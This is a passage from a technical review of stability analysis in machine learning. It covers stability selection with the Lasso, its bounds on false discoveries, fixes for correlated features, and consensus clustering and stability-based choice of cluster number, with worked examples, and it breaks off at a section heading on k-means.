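# Stability analysis in machine learning: why it is little used, and whether it can test any interpretation method

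## What stability analysis is, and the claim that it fits any interpretation method

Stability analysis is a way of checking findings from data. The analyst repeats the whole analysis many times, makes a small random change before each repeat, and trusts only the findings that keep appearing. The method is well established for picking out the variables that matter in a large data set and for deciding whether the groups in a data set are real, but it is uncommon elsewhere in machine learning. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, a review of how scientists use machine learning to make discoveries, Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) held that it could be used with any procedure that turns data or a model into something a person can read. Whether they are right depends on assumptions that are easy to miss in the cases where the method works well.

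### Why an interpretation is hard to check

A prediction can be checked against the right answer. To test a model that predicts which patients will recover, for example, an analyst fits it on one part of the records, the training set, and counts its mistakes on the rest, the test set.

An interpretation can't be checked this way. The term covers any human-readable finding from data or from a trained model, such as a list of important features (a feature is one measured variable, such as age), a division of tumours into subtypes, or a circuit, meaning a subset of a neural network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. Nobody has the true list of important features to compare a result with. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) write in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* that ground-truth interpretations are so rarely available that many researchers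 use stability as a practical substitute.

The lack of a known correct answer matters more because many procedures return a result even when there is nothing to find. K-means, a standard method for sorting data points into groups, always returns the number of groups, k, that the analyst chooses. With k = 4, it divides even a cloud of points with no clusters into four groups. Feature selection, as Allen and colleagues point out, likewise returns a subset of the features whether or not only a few of them matter.

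Neural networks have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotion. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. When the network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal signals correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual level of significance. A simple classifier that used the network's activity also did better than it should have. The correlations are no longer significant after a standard correction for running many tests. The paper's harder cases are effects that look large compared with pure chance but are unremarkable when compared with results from an untrained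 network.

Held-out data can still help with some interpretations. For example, an analyst can group the training set, train a classifier to recognise the groups, and check whether its labels for the test set agree with a fresh grouping of that set. But Allen and colleagues say it is unclear what predictive model to build for other findings, such as an association between two variables or a list of anomalies. Even when there is an obvious model, the interpretation depends on one random split and might change with another. Accurate prediction also doesn't show that the accompanying interpretation is reliable. Gan and colleagues ran popular methods on benchmark data sets, with 100 repeats, and found no association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its interpretations.

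### The five steps

The analyst reruns the interpretation procedure, which is every step that leads from data or a model to the finding, including any model fitting.

1. Perturb. Make a small random change. The usual choices are to keep a random part of the data (a subsample), to draw a new data set of the same size from the old one with repeats allowed (a bootstrap sample), to add a little noise, or to change the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a computation.
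2. Rerun. Carry out the whole procedure again under that change, and do this many times.
3. Match. Decide which findings from different reruns count as the same. The rule for deciding is the matching rule.
4. Count. Work out each finding's selection frequency, the share of reruns in which it appears.
5. Apply a threshold. Keep the findings whose selection frequency passes a cut-off.

Allen and colleagues present the method as three steps and include matching results across reruns in the last one. This causes no problem for lists of named features, since "age" in one rerun is "age" in the next. But groups can't be matched by label, because the group labeled 1 in one rerun may be labeled 3 in another. Consensus clustering, the version of the method for groups, therefore records which pairs of points are grouped together and ignores the labels.

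In a hypothetical example, a data set has 20 features, and a procedure selects the three most important. On the full data, it selects A, B and C. Ten reruns on random subsamples select {A, B, C} four times, {A, B, D} twice, and {A, C, E}, {A, B, F}, {B, D, E} and {A, C, D} once each.

| Feature | Reruns that name it | Selection frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
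| C | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| D | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| E | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| F | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |

A threshold of 0.7 keeps A and B but drops C, which the single run had also listed. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 restores C. The table doesn't show which threshold is right, but chance gives a useful baseline: selecting three of 20 features at random would include any given feature in 15% of reruns on average.

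Selection frequency describes one finding at a time. For the agreement between two whole results, a common measure is the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The index runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} share two features out of four distinct ones, so their index is 2/4 = 0.5. This is lower than the two-thirds of each list that matches, because swapping a feature both shrinks the overlap and enlarges the union. Over all 45 pairs of the ten reruns, the index averages about 0.50, compared with the roughly 0.09 that random picking would give.

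Selections can be less stable on real data. Efron and Gong (1983) worked with records of 155 hepatitis patients, 33 of whom had died. A three-stage procedure had selected four of 19 candidate variables, and the prediction rule built on those four misclassified 16% of the patients with complete data. They then reran all three stages on 500 bootstrap samples. Only the physician's prognosis was selected in more than half of the reruns (59%). Bilirubin concentration was selected in 48%, ascites (fluid in the abdomen) in 37% and malaise in 35%. An account of the same work in Scientific American (1983) lists the variables selected in the last ten reruns. One rerun kept only ascites and the next kept only bilirubin, a Jaccard index of zero, while another kept six variables. According to the article, the original four "cannot be taken very seriously". The whole procedure needs to be rerun because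 repeating only the final curve fitting, with the four variables already fixed, would not have revealed this instability.

The idea grew out of resampling, the practice of making new data sets from an old one. Yu (2013), in *Stability*, traces resampling back through Efron's 1979 bootstrap to work in the 1940s. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can make large changes in its result. Yu's essay made stability a minimum requirement for scientific conclusions.

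Allen and colleagues credit the stability principle to a 2010 paper by Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann on feature selection, but the hepatitis study shows that the counting is much older. Efron and Gong acknowledged that they had no theory for interpreting their frequencies. The 2010 method, stability selection, supplied one for its own setting.

Yu argues for the requirement from practical experience with brain scans. Volunteers can lie in a scanner only for so long, and scanner time costs money, so the experimenter must judge whether to collect two hours of data, or ten minutes more or less. If ten minutes less data would have changed a conclusion, that conclusion depends on the experimenter's judgement and is of little use to a reader interested in the brain.

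### Stable, reproducible, replicable, true

Stability is easy to confuse with reproducibility and replicability. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question and each collect their own data.

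A result can be reproducible but badly unstable. If an analyst publishes the data and code and fixes the random seed, everyone who reruns the analysis gets the same answer, even if that answer depends on chance. Stability analysis deliberately varies sources of chance, such as the random seed, to see whether the answer changes.

A result can also be stable and fail to replicate, because every subsample is drawn from the same original sample and inherits its oddities. Scientific American gives the example of estimating the correlation between students' admission test scores and their college grades from a sample of 15 law schools. If the 15 schools had by chance fallen almost exactly on a straight line, every bootstrap sample would have fallen on that line too. The estimated correlation would then have seemed almost perfectly precise, even though the correlation across all 82 American law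 schools at the time was 0.761. The article adds that a few samples will always mislead in this way, and that there is no way to know in advance which ones.

Terminology varies between papers. Gan and colleagues use "replicability" for whether code and pipeline run easily on unseen data, and "reliability" for closeness to the ground truth. In learning theory, "stability" usually concerns a model's predictions or losses rather than interpretations.

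Stability does not show that a result is true. A program that ignores its input and always prints A, B and C has selection frequencies of 1 and a Jaccard index of 1 between any two reruns, but its output contains no information about the data.

### The claim and its four premises

Allen and colleagues write that researchers have studied stability analysis for feature selection, interactions between features, graphical models (maps of which variables depend on which), principal component analysis and clustering, but that it "has not been widely applied in other areas of machine learning". They add that the idea "is rather general and could be applied to any IML [interpretable machine learning] procedure".

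Interpretable machine learning (IML), as they define it, is the use of machine learning to produce human-understandable insights into data, a trained model or a model's output. "Any" interpretation method therefore covers a wide range, including a heat map of the pixels behind one image label and a circuit in a language model.

The claim that stability analysis fits any interpretation method has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that anybody can rerun any procedure on altered data and inspect the output, which is true but not very interesting. The strong reading is that doing so helps distinguish credible findings from artefacts. Only the strong reading would give researchers elsewhere in machine learning a reason to adopt the method. It assumes that there is a suitable change to make and a sound way to compare results, that enough reruns are feasible, and that agreement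 among them is evidence. Allen and colleagues do not state these as premises, but the difficulties they list soon afterwards include doubts about all four.

Yu insists that stability has a meaning only relative to a particular aim and perturbation. When the data are separate and interchangeable records, such as patients, statisticians readily agree that subsampling or the bootstrap is adequate. When the records depend on one another, as in a time series, statisticians need a more careful method. For a circuit in a trained network, it is not obvious what to perturb. One could vary the example inputs, the random seed of the circuit search or the network itself, and each choice tests a different claim.

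Comparing results across resamples has long been difficult. The Scientific American article describes a map of rainfall acidity that two Stanford researchers had drawn from 2,000 measurements at nine weather stations. They resampled the measurements and redrew the map. Corridors of high or low acidity on the original shrank to islands on some of the new maps. The change was easy to see, but there was no accepted measure of how much a set of contour lines varies. Many machine-learning interpretations are more like that map than like a list of named features, so their variation is also hard to measure.

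According to the same article, 1,000 bootstrap reruns of a correlation took under a second of computer time and cost less than a dollar in 1983. Refitting a large model takes much more computation, and Allen and colleagues name very large data sets and deep learning as cases where repeated fitting becomes a burden.

The remaining premise is that agreement is evidence. A finding produced by sampling noise should change when the noise changes, so a finding that vanishes under small perturbations is more likely to be an artefact. This is a good reason to distrust unstable findings but a weaker reason to trust stable ones, since a mistake built into the procedure will recur in every rerun. In the preprint of their review, Allen and colleagues imagine someone fitting a linear model to data that a linear model describes badly. The same features may keep appearing without being the ones that matter,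 and two different methods may each be stable while contradicting each other. They conclude that stability is necessary but not sufficient to show that a finding is reliable.

Even calling stability necessary needs some care, as one of their own examples shows. The lasso, a regression method that drops most features from the model, tends to keep only one of a set of closely correlated features, and which one it keeps can differ from subsample to subsample. If two near-duplicate features both matter, each may turn up in only about half the reruns and miss the threshold. The finding that at least one of them matters may still be solid, and an analyst who discards both features loses it.

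## Feature selection: how repeated fitting limits false discoveries

Stability selection provides the theory that Efron and Gong lacked for their selection frequencies. Under certain assumptions, it caps the average number of false discoveries in the final list.

### The Lasso and the problem of tuning it

Analysts usually run stability selection around the Lasso. Ordinary linear regression predicts an outcome y from a weighted sum of the features x, and chooses the weights β that make the squared errors smallest. The Lasso adds a charge for large weights. It minimises

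Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where i runs over the records, j runs over the features, and the analyst sets the penalty λ. The charge pushes many weights to exactly zero. The features with non-zero weights are the selection, so a large λ gives a short list and a small λ a long one.

The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one whose model best predicts held-out records, but with that value the Lasso tends to select too many features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann demonstrated this in *Stability Selection* (2009), the preprint of their 2010 paper, using the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2. They left six promising genes unchanged and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples, which broke any link between those genes and vitamin production. The cross-validated Lasso still selected 14 of the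 shuffled genes. Changing λ didn't solve the problem, because whenever λ was small enough for the Lasso to select all six unshuffled genes, it also selected many shuffled ones.

### Stability selection step by step

1. Draw a random half of the records, without repeats.
2. Run the Lasso on that half over a range of λ values, and note which features it selects at each one.
3. Do this about 100 times, with a fresh random half each time.
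4. For every feature, work out the selection frequency at each λ and take the highest.
5. Keep the features whose highest frequency reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

On the vitamin data, the ordinary Lasso fit separated three of the six real genes from the shuffled ones, while selection frequency separated at least four. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the exact frequency threshold made little difference to the results between 0.6 and 0.9. However, Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, cite several studies in which the results were sensitive to the threshold even within that range.

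### The bound on false discoveries

The main theorem of the 2009 preprint is

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

V is the number of false discoveries, meaning features in the final list whose true weight is zero. E(V) is the average of V over many hypothetical data sets from the same source. The number of candidate features is p, the threshold is π, and q is the average number of different features that the Lasso selects from one half-sample at any λ in the range.

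With p = 1,000 features and q = 20, a threshold of π = 0.9 gives a bound of 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5, or at most one false discovery for every two data sets, on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the bound to 400 / (0.2 × 1,000) = 2. Doubling q to 40 would quadruple both figures. As π falls towards one half, the bound grows without limit, so it gives no useful limit on false discoveries among features that appear in only half of the reruns.

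In practice, the analyst can choose how many false discoveries to tolerate and then solve for q. Tolerating one at π = 0.9 gives q = √(0.8 × 1,000), or about 28. The analyst then sets the range of λ so that about 28 features enter on each half-sample, which removes the need to guess the right λ.

The bound is of little use unless there are many candidate features. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes an interpretable machine-learning tool for DNA and RNA sequences, makes this point about its own use of the method. With ten candidates and five selected per half-sample, the bound is 3.1 false discoveries at π = 0.9. At π = 0.6 it is 12.5, which is more than the total number of features.

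### Why the proof needs its assumptions

The theorem assumes that the records are independent draws from one source, that the selector does no worse than random guessing, and that the noise features are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that swapping one noise feature for another would not change the selection probabilities.

The proof can be followed for a single noise feature, with p = 1,000, q = 20 and π = 0.9. The Lasso selects an average of 20 of the 1,000 features, or 2%, on each half-sample. Suppose this noise feature's chance of selection is at most 2%. If the records are split into two non-overlapping halves, the halves are independent, so the chance that the Lasso selects the feature on both is at most 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

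A feature that meets a 90% threshold is missing from at most 10% of the half-samples. Each split has two halves, so these absences affect at most 20% of the splits, and the feature must appear in both halves of at least 80% of them. For a general threshold π, this minimum share is 2π − 1. A noise feature's share averages at most 0.0004, but it must reach at least 0.8 for the feature to pass. By Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, the chance of this is at most 0.0004 / 0.8 = 0.0005. With at most 1,000 noise features, the expected number that pass is therefore at most 0.5, as before.

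The two assumptions about selection justify the 2%. If the selector does no worse than guessing, the noise features have an average chance of selection of at most q/p. Exchangeability then gives every noise feature that average chance. Without exchangeability, the formula can be badly wrong. For example, a selector might always find the ten features that matter but also always pick the same ten noise features. This selector is far better than guessing, and q is still 20, so the formula still gives 0.5 at π = 0.9, but every final list contains ten false discoveries.

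The proof is also the reason the subsamples contain half the records. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014) warn in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* against changing this size, because larger subsamples would need a different bound.

Real noise features are rarely exchangeable. Hofner and colleagues explain that, in practice, all noise features would need the same chance of selection, and therefore, for example, the same correlation with the features that matter. Meinshausen and Bühlmann conceded that the assumption was stronger than one would wish, and tested what happens on data that probably violate it. They simulated outcomes for two real sets of features, one of them the vitamin genes, so that they knew which features mattered. The number of false discoveries stayed close to the intended level across 72 settings, with 20 runs of each.

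A negative control tested the methods on data with nothing to find. The task was to map which genes depend on which, with 160 genes and 12,720 possible links. Each gene's values were shuffled separately, so the correct map had no links. A Lasso-type method still drew many links, while stability selection drew very few or none.

### Complementary pairs: fewer assumptions, a different count

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, dropped both assumptions about selection with a seemingly minor change to the procedure. After drawing a random half of the records, the analyst also runs the selector on the other half. Shah and Samworth recommend 50 such complementary pairs, or 100 fits, the same number as before.

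The original theorem assumes that the method uses every possible half-sample, which is impractical because 100 records have about 10²⁹ of them. With pairing, the new bound holds for any number of pairs, even one, because each pair supplies the two independent halves that the proof relies on.

The drawback is that the bound now counts features with a low selection probability, whether or not they are noise. Low usually means that the selector would pick the feature from a random half-sized data set with a probability of q/p or less. On average, the final list contains at most (q/p) / (2π − 1) times as many of these features as a single half-sample run selects. With q = 20, p = 1,000 and π = 0.9, that is one fortieth. A single run selects 20 features in total, so the final list contains at most 0.5 low-probability features on average. The earlier bound gave the same number for noise features.

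In the example where the selector always picks ten noise features, each of them has a selection probability of 1. The new bound does not count them, so it remains correct even though the list contains these ten false discoveries. If the two original assumptions hold, every noise feature has a low selection probability, so the new bound covers all false discoveries.

Shah and Samworth also tightened the bound by assuming that, for a low-probability feature, the share of pairs in which both halves select it has a distribution with a single peak. Under this assumption, the limit in the running example falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. Hofner and colleagues report that the assumption generally seems to hold in practice.

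### Near-copies that miss the threshold

The Lasso's habit of keeping one of several correlated features causes a different problem. Here stability selection loses something real. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for a simple case. The outcome depends strongly on a hidden variable and less strongly on an observed one, C. The data contain two slightly noisy copies of the hidden variable, A and A′. With enough records, the Lasso almost always selects one of the copies first, each about half the time, and then C. In round numbers, 100 reruns look like this:

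| Finding | Reruns with the finding | Selection frequency | Passes a threshold of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.5 | No |
| A′ | 50 | 0.5 | No |
| C | 100 | 1.0 | Yes |
| A or A′ | 100 | 1.0 | Yes |

The final list contains only C, although either copy would predict the outcome better than C. The problem gets worse with more copies, because each of ten equally good copies gets about a tenth of the selections. In a simulation with 200 records, ten copies and ten weaker real features, many of the weaker features were selected more often than the copies.

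Gene data often contain features that are nearly copies of each other. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) describes two pairs of genes linked to the outlook for breast cancer patients. H3F3A and EIF5B have a correlation of 0.974, and IL1RN and IAPP have a correlation of 0.994. If one rerun selects H3F3A and IL1RN and another selects EIF5B and IAPP, the two selections have a Jaccard index of zero, yet the two models make almost the same predictions.

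Cluster stability selection, in the last row of the table, addresses this problem. The analyst sorts the features into groups of near-copies and counts a group as selected whenever any member appears. Faletto and Bien showed that the complementary-pairs bound still holds, with groups in place of features. Grouping reduces the number of candidates, so if 1,000 features form 400 groups and each half-sample selects 20 groups, the bound at π = 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 1.25. For prediction, Faletto and Bien suggest averaging the members of a group, for instance with more weight on those that the Lasso selects more often. The finding also changes from "A matters" to "something that A and A′ share matters", which is all the data could support.

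The theorem holds for any grouping of features, but a bad grouping can produce a useless finding. For example, if a group contains 50 unrelated noise features, each with a 2% chance of selection, at least one of them will be selected in about 64% of half-samples, so the group could pass a threshold of 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues avoid fixed groups by treating two sets of features as similar to the extent that weighted sums of one set can reproduce weighted sums of the other. They report several interchangeable models instead of a single list. On one synthetic data set with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection kept no features, cluster stability selection kept 8 and their method kept 12. The prediction errors were 17.38, 9.20 and 0.32, respectively. But they designed that data set to show the problem, and on the real breast cancer data their method's predictions were comparable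 to or better than those of the other methods. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) instead transforms the features to remove their correlations before running the Lasso.

### Wrong features that keep coming back

Correlation can also make an irrelevant feature look stable. In *2D Stability Selection*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) simulated 100 records with 1,000 features, five of them relevant. Ten of the irrelevant features were correlated with those five. Over 100 half-samples, the Lasso selected the ten irrelevant features 47% of the time on average, and the four weaker relevant ones 56% of the time. More reruns wouldn't help, because the correlation between the features is present in every subsample.

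Hofner and colleagues had argued that such cases hardly matter, because a feature with an above-average chance of selection is difficult to think of as noise. This is reasonable for prediction, where a good substitute for the right feature is enough. It is much less reasonable for finding drug targets, one of the uses Shah and Samworth give for their method, because a gene that is only correlated with the right gene is the wrong target.

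Nouraie and colleagues therefore perturb the features as well as the records. They add random noise to every feature value, repeat the analysis at increasing noise levels, and keep the features that are still selected. With noise half as large as a feature's standard deviation, the selection frequency of the ten irrelevant features fell to 9%. At slightly lower noise levels, the weaker relevant features stayed between 54% and 62%. But the noise can also make selection worse. On average, adding noise has the same effect as adding a penalty on the squared weights. An elastic net, which is the Lasso plus that penalty, excluded the irrelevant features equally well without added noise. The gain therefore seems to come from a better selector rather than a stricter stability test.

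The 2009 preprint already contained a related method, the randomised Lasso, which gives each feature a randomly chosen penalty in every rerun. On the vitamin data, it ranked all six real genes above every shuffled one. The popular Python machine-learning library scikit-learn included the method but later removed it.

### Getting longer lists for the same error limit

Ordinary stability selection is very conservative. Melikechi and Miller simulated data sets with 200 records and 1,000 features, 20 of which mattered. The cross-validated Lasso found about 14 of the 20, along with more than 50 false ones. Stability selection usually made no false discoveries, fewer than its target allowed, but it also found few of the real features. In a larger comparison, *High-dimensional regression in practice*, Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) tried seven methods in 2,394 simulated settings. They recommended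 stability selection when the priority is to keep false discoveries low, but other methods were better at finding real features. All the settings suited the methods, because the outcome was a weighted sum of a few features plus noise.

Melikechi and Miller propose integrated path stability selection, which uses more of the information from the same reruns. The original method takes a feature's highest selection frequency over the range of λ. The integrated method converts each frequency to a score and averages the scores over the range, so a feature needs to do well over much of it. One scoring function gives a frequency x a score of (2x − 1)² when x is at least one half and zero otherwise, so a frequency of 0.9 scores 0.64 and a frequency of 0.6 scores only 0.04.

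This allows a much tighter bound. In the original formula, the numerator above the threshold term is q²/p, or 0.4 for q = 20 and p = 1,000. For the squared score, it is about 0.008 with 50 pairs if q is the same at every λ. The gain is less than fiftyfold because the new threshold applies to average scores, which are lower than frequencies. The tighter bound also assumes a limit on how often both halves can select a noise feature in several separate pairs. This limit does not follow from the independence of two halves, because all the pairs come from one data set. Melikechi and Miller examine this assumption empirically.

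The simulations covered 24 experiments with 100 data sets each. In nearly every experiment, the new method's number of false discoveries was closer to the target, and it usually found more real features. On 62 colon tissue samples with 1,908 genes, and a target of at most half a false discovery, the original method selected one gene and the integrated versions selected up to 16. A literature search linked all 16 to colon cancer, but this is weaker evidence than the simulations, where the real features are known.

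The newest work extends the method to other selectors and questions:

- Melikechi, Dunson and Miller (2024), in *Nonparametric IPSS*, replace the Lasso with importance scores from random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees and can capture relationships that aren't straight lines.
- Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi (2026), in *Causal Stability Selection*, look for features that change how well a treatment works. When they ran the Lasso on estimated treatment effects in a simulation, over 80% of its selections were false on average. Their version comes with a bound on the number of false discoveries.
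- *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) starts from selectors that make random choices of their own. It reruns them on the same full data set and combines the results, while limiting the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features.

### What makes feature selection an easy case

Features have fixed names, so matching them across reruns is trivial, and the analyst knows all p candidates before the first rerun. The counting depends on this, and so does the proof, which follows one feature across two halves of the data and then sums over the p candidates. The trouble with near-copies is a mild failure of naming, since two names stand for nearly the same thing.

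Each rerun also either selects a feature or doesn't, so the analyst only has to count how often each feature is selected. If a model produces importance scores, the analyst can treat a set number of top features as selected, as *SeqMaestro* does for decision trees. Rankings and groupings need a different kind of comparison.

Finally, the repeated fits take little computing time. When there are more features than records, the time for a Lasso fit grows roughly with the square of the number of records, so fitting a half-sample takes about a quarter as long as a full fit, and 100 half-samples take about as long as 25 full fits. Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that this is about three times as long as ten-fold cross-validation, which many analysts would run anyway. With 1,000 features and 100 records, the whole procedure took about 10 seconds on a 2009 processor. The tree-based versions from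 Melikechi and colleagues take under 20 seconds for 5,000 features and 500 records. However, the time depends on what the analyst has to refit. Causal stability selection must also retrain a model of the treatment effect for every subsample, so the whole analysis is slow if that model is slow to train.

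## Clustering: how it is done and when a stable result is wrong

Methods such as k-means number their K clusters arbitrarily, so an analyst can't use the numbers to count how often a cluster recurs across reruns, as they could with the names of features.

### Comparing clusterings whose labels are arbitrary

Suppose k-means sorts five points, P to T, into two clusters in four reruns. The fourth rerun uses a subsample without T.

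| Rerun | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |

Reruns 1 and 2 disagree on every label, yet their clusters are identical.

One remedy is consensus clustering, which compares pairs of points. Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, proposed a consensus matrix with one entry for each pair:

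M(i, j) = (reruns that put i and j in the same cluster) / (reruns that include both i and j)

The denominator is needed because a subsample leaves some points out. For the five points, the matrix is

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

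If all reruns agreed, every entry would be 0 or 1. Here P and Q always stay together, as do S and T, and all the disagreement comes from R. Monti and colleagues also score each cluster by averaging the entries within it. The cluster {S, T} scores 1, and {P, Q, R} scores 0.83.

The other remedy keeps the labels but renames them to make two clusterings agree as well as possible. The minimal matching distance is the share of points that still disagree after the best renaming:

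d(C, C′) = min over π of (1/n) × (number of points x with C(x) ≠ π(C′(x)))

C and C′ are the two clusterings, n is the number of points, and π runs over all ways of renaming the K labels. Reruns 1 and 2 have a distance of 0, because swapping the two labels removes every disagreement. Reruns 1 and 3 have a distance of 0.2, because R is the only one of the five points whose label differs. Reruns 3 and 4 share only four points, so a difference in R's label alone gives a distance of 0.25.

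Ten cluster labels can be renamed in 3,628,800 ways, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best renaming without trying them all. *Rare Genomic Subtype Discovery from RNA-seq via Autoencoder Embeddings and Stability-Aware Clustering* (2025) uses it to match the cluster labels across 20 k-means runs with different random seeds on kidney tumour data, then computes a Jaccard index for each cluster.

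If two subsamples have few points in common, the analyst can extend each clustering to new points by assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre. *MNAR-k-means* (2026), a paper on clustering incomplete data, describes a widely used procedure of this kind. The analyst splits the data into three parts, clusters two of them separately, uses each clustering to label the third, and measures how much the two sets of labels disagree.

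### Using instability to choose K

Stability is a popular way of choosing K. In *Clustering stability*, an overview of the theory, von Luxburg (2010) defines instability as the expected distance between the clusterings of two samples:

Instab(K, n) = E[d(C_K(S), C_K(S′))]

S and S′ are independent samples of n points from the same source, C_K(S) is the clustering of S into K clusters, and E is the average over all such pairs of samples. An analyst with only one data set perturbs it repeatedly and averages the distances between the resulting clusterings. For the five points, the average over the six pairs of reruns is about 0.11. The analyst repeats this for K = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and chooses the K with the lowest instability. The analyst leaves out K = 1 because a single cluster is always perfectly stable.

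Four clusters at the corners of a square illustrate the reasoning. With K = 2, k-means can split the square horizontally or vertically, depending on the sample. With K = 5, it has to cut one of the four clusters in half, and which one also depends on the sample. Only K = 4 gives the same answer every time.

### Why the wrong K can be perfectly stable

The square is a misleading example because it is symmetric. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed that the instability comes from the symmetry, not from choosing the wrong number of clusters.

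Their argument starts from what k-means tries to minimise. This is its objective, the average squared distance from each point to the nearest of K centres:

Q = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − cₖ‖²

where xᵢ is a data point and cₖ is a centre. They consider an idealised k-means that always finds the centres with the lowest Q.

Suppose the data contain three tight clusters of equal size. Two are 2 units apart, and the third is 10 units from both. With K = 2, k-means has to merge two of the three, and their shared centre lies halfway between them. Merging the close pair leaves two thirds of the points about 1 unit from their centre, which adds about 2/3 × 1² = 0.67 to Q. Merging the distant cluster with one of the others adds about 2/3 × 5² = 16.7. k-means therefore merges the close pair in every reasonably large sample, so K = 2 is stable even though there are three clusters.

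If all three clusters are instead 10 units apart, the three possible mergers are equally good, and which one is chosen depends on chance in the sampling. Two samples lead to different mergers two thirds of the time, and when they do, a third of the points are assigned differently even after the cluster labels are matched as well as possible. The instability is therefore about 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. K = 2 is equally wrong in both cases, but a stability test rejects it only when the clusters are equally spaced.

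If the objective has a single best solution for the whole population, the instability of idealised k-means falls to zero as the sample grows. With enough data, the best clustering of any sample is close to the best clustering of the population, so two samples give similar clusterings. This holds even if K does not match the number of clusters. If several solutions tie for best because of a symmetry, the instability stays above zero. Ben-David, Pál and Simon completed the result for k-means in *Stability of k-Means Clustering* (2007) by showing that stability depends on the number of best solutions, whether or not a symmetry produces them.

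Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so there is usually a single best solution for every K. Even data with no clusters can give a stable result. If the points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best solution for any K is to cut the line into K equal pieces, so idealised k-means is stable at every K.

Ben-David and colleagues also give an example where a tiny change in the data makes an unstable result stable. Half of the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16, so there are two clusters. With K = 3, splitting the left cluster is exactly as good as splitting the right one, so the result is unstable. If the right cluster has slightly more than half of the points, splitting it becomes the single best solution, and K = 3 is stable. They conclude that it is "an exception rather than the rule" for stability to pick the right number of clusters.

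They also explain why this problem doesn't arise in prediction. If two classifiers make equally few errors, it doesn't matter which one the analyst gets. In clustering, the analyst wants the finding itself, and two clusterings with the same score can be different findings.

*Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025), a study of short texts, had a result that fits the theorem. It reran a clustering 100 times on 80% of the texts, and did the same with 80% of the dimensions of their numerical representation and with new random seeds. Stability hardly changed with K. It dipped slightly at K = 3 but stayed within one standard deviation of the other values, so it ruled out no value of K. The study still treats high stability as a sign of genuine patterns, which the theorem gives good reason to doubt.

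### What remains with a finite sample

The theorem describes the limit as the sample grows indefinitely. Real samples are finite, and instability may shrink more slowly for some values of K than for others. Von Luxburg describes work by Ohad Shamir and Naftali Tishby, who multiplied the instability by √n to cancel the shrinking. The scaled instability settles at a value that usually differs from one K to another.

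These differences come from points near the cluster boundaries. A new sample shifts each boundary slightly, and the points that the boundary passes over change clusters. If K is too large, at least one boundary cuts through a real cluster, where the points are dense, so many of them change. If K is too small, the boundaries can still run through the empty space between clusters, where there are few points to change. Instability can therefore show that K is too large, but generally not that it is too small.

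Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that a clustering with few points near its boundaries must be stable, but they also constructed stable clusterings whose boundaries run through dense regions. Von Luxburg considers these examples artificial and expects them to be rare in practice. Knowing when a sample is large enough is a harder problem, because Ben-David and von Luxburg also showed that no guarantee can cover every possible source of data.

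In a finite sample, two different clusterings can also have almost the same score, so chance can decide between them even though one would win with unlimited data. Li and Cao (2026), in *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering*, show when a nearly optimal score guarantees a nearly correct clustering. For k-means, the share of misplaced points is at most a constant times (D/γ)² × δ, where D is the radius of the widest cluster, γ is the gap between clusters, and δ measures how far the score is from the best possible. For clusters of radius 1, narrowing the gap from 2 to 0.2 makes this limit 100 times looser. The guarantee applies to a given reference clustering with a fixed number of clusters, K, so it doesn't help with choosing K.

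### Real k-means gets stuck

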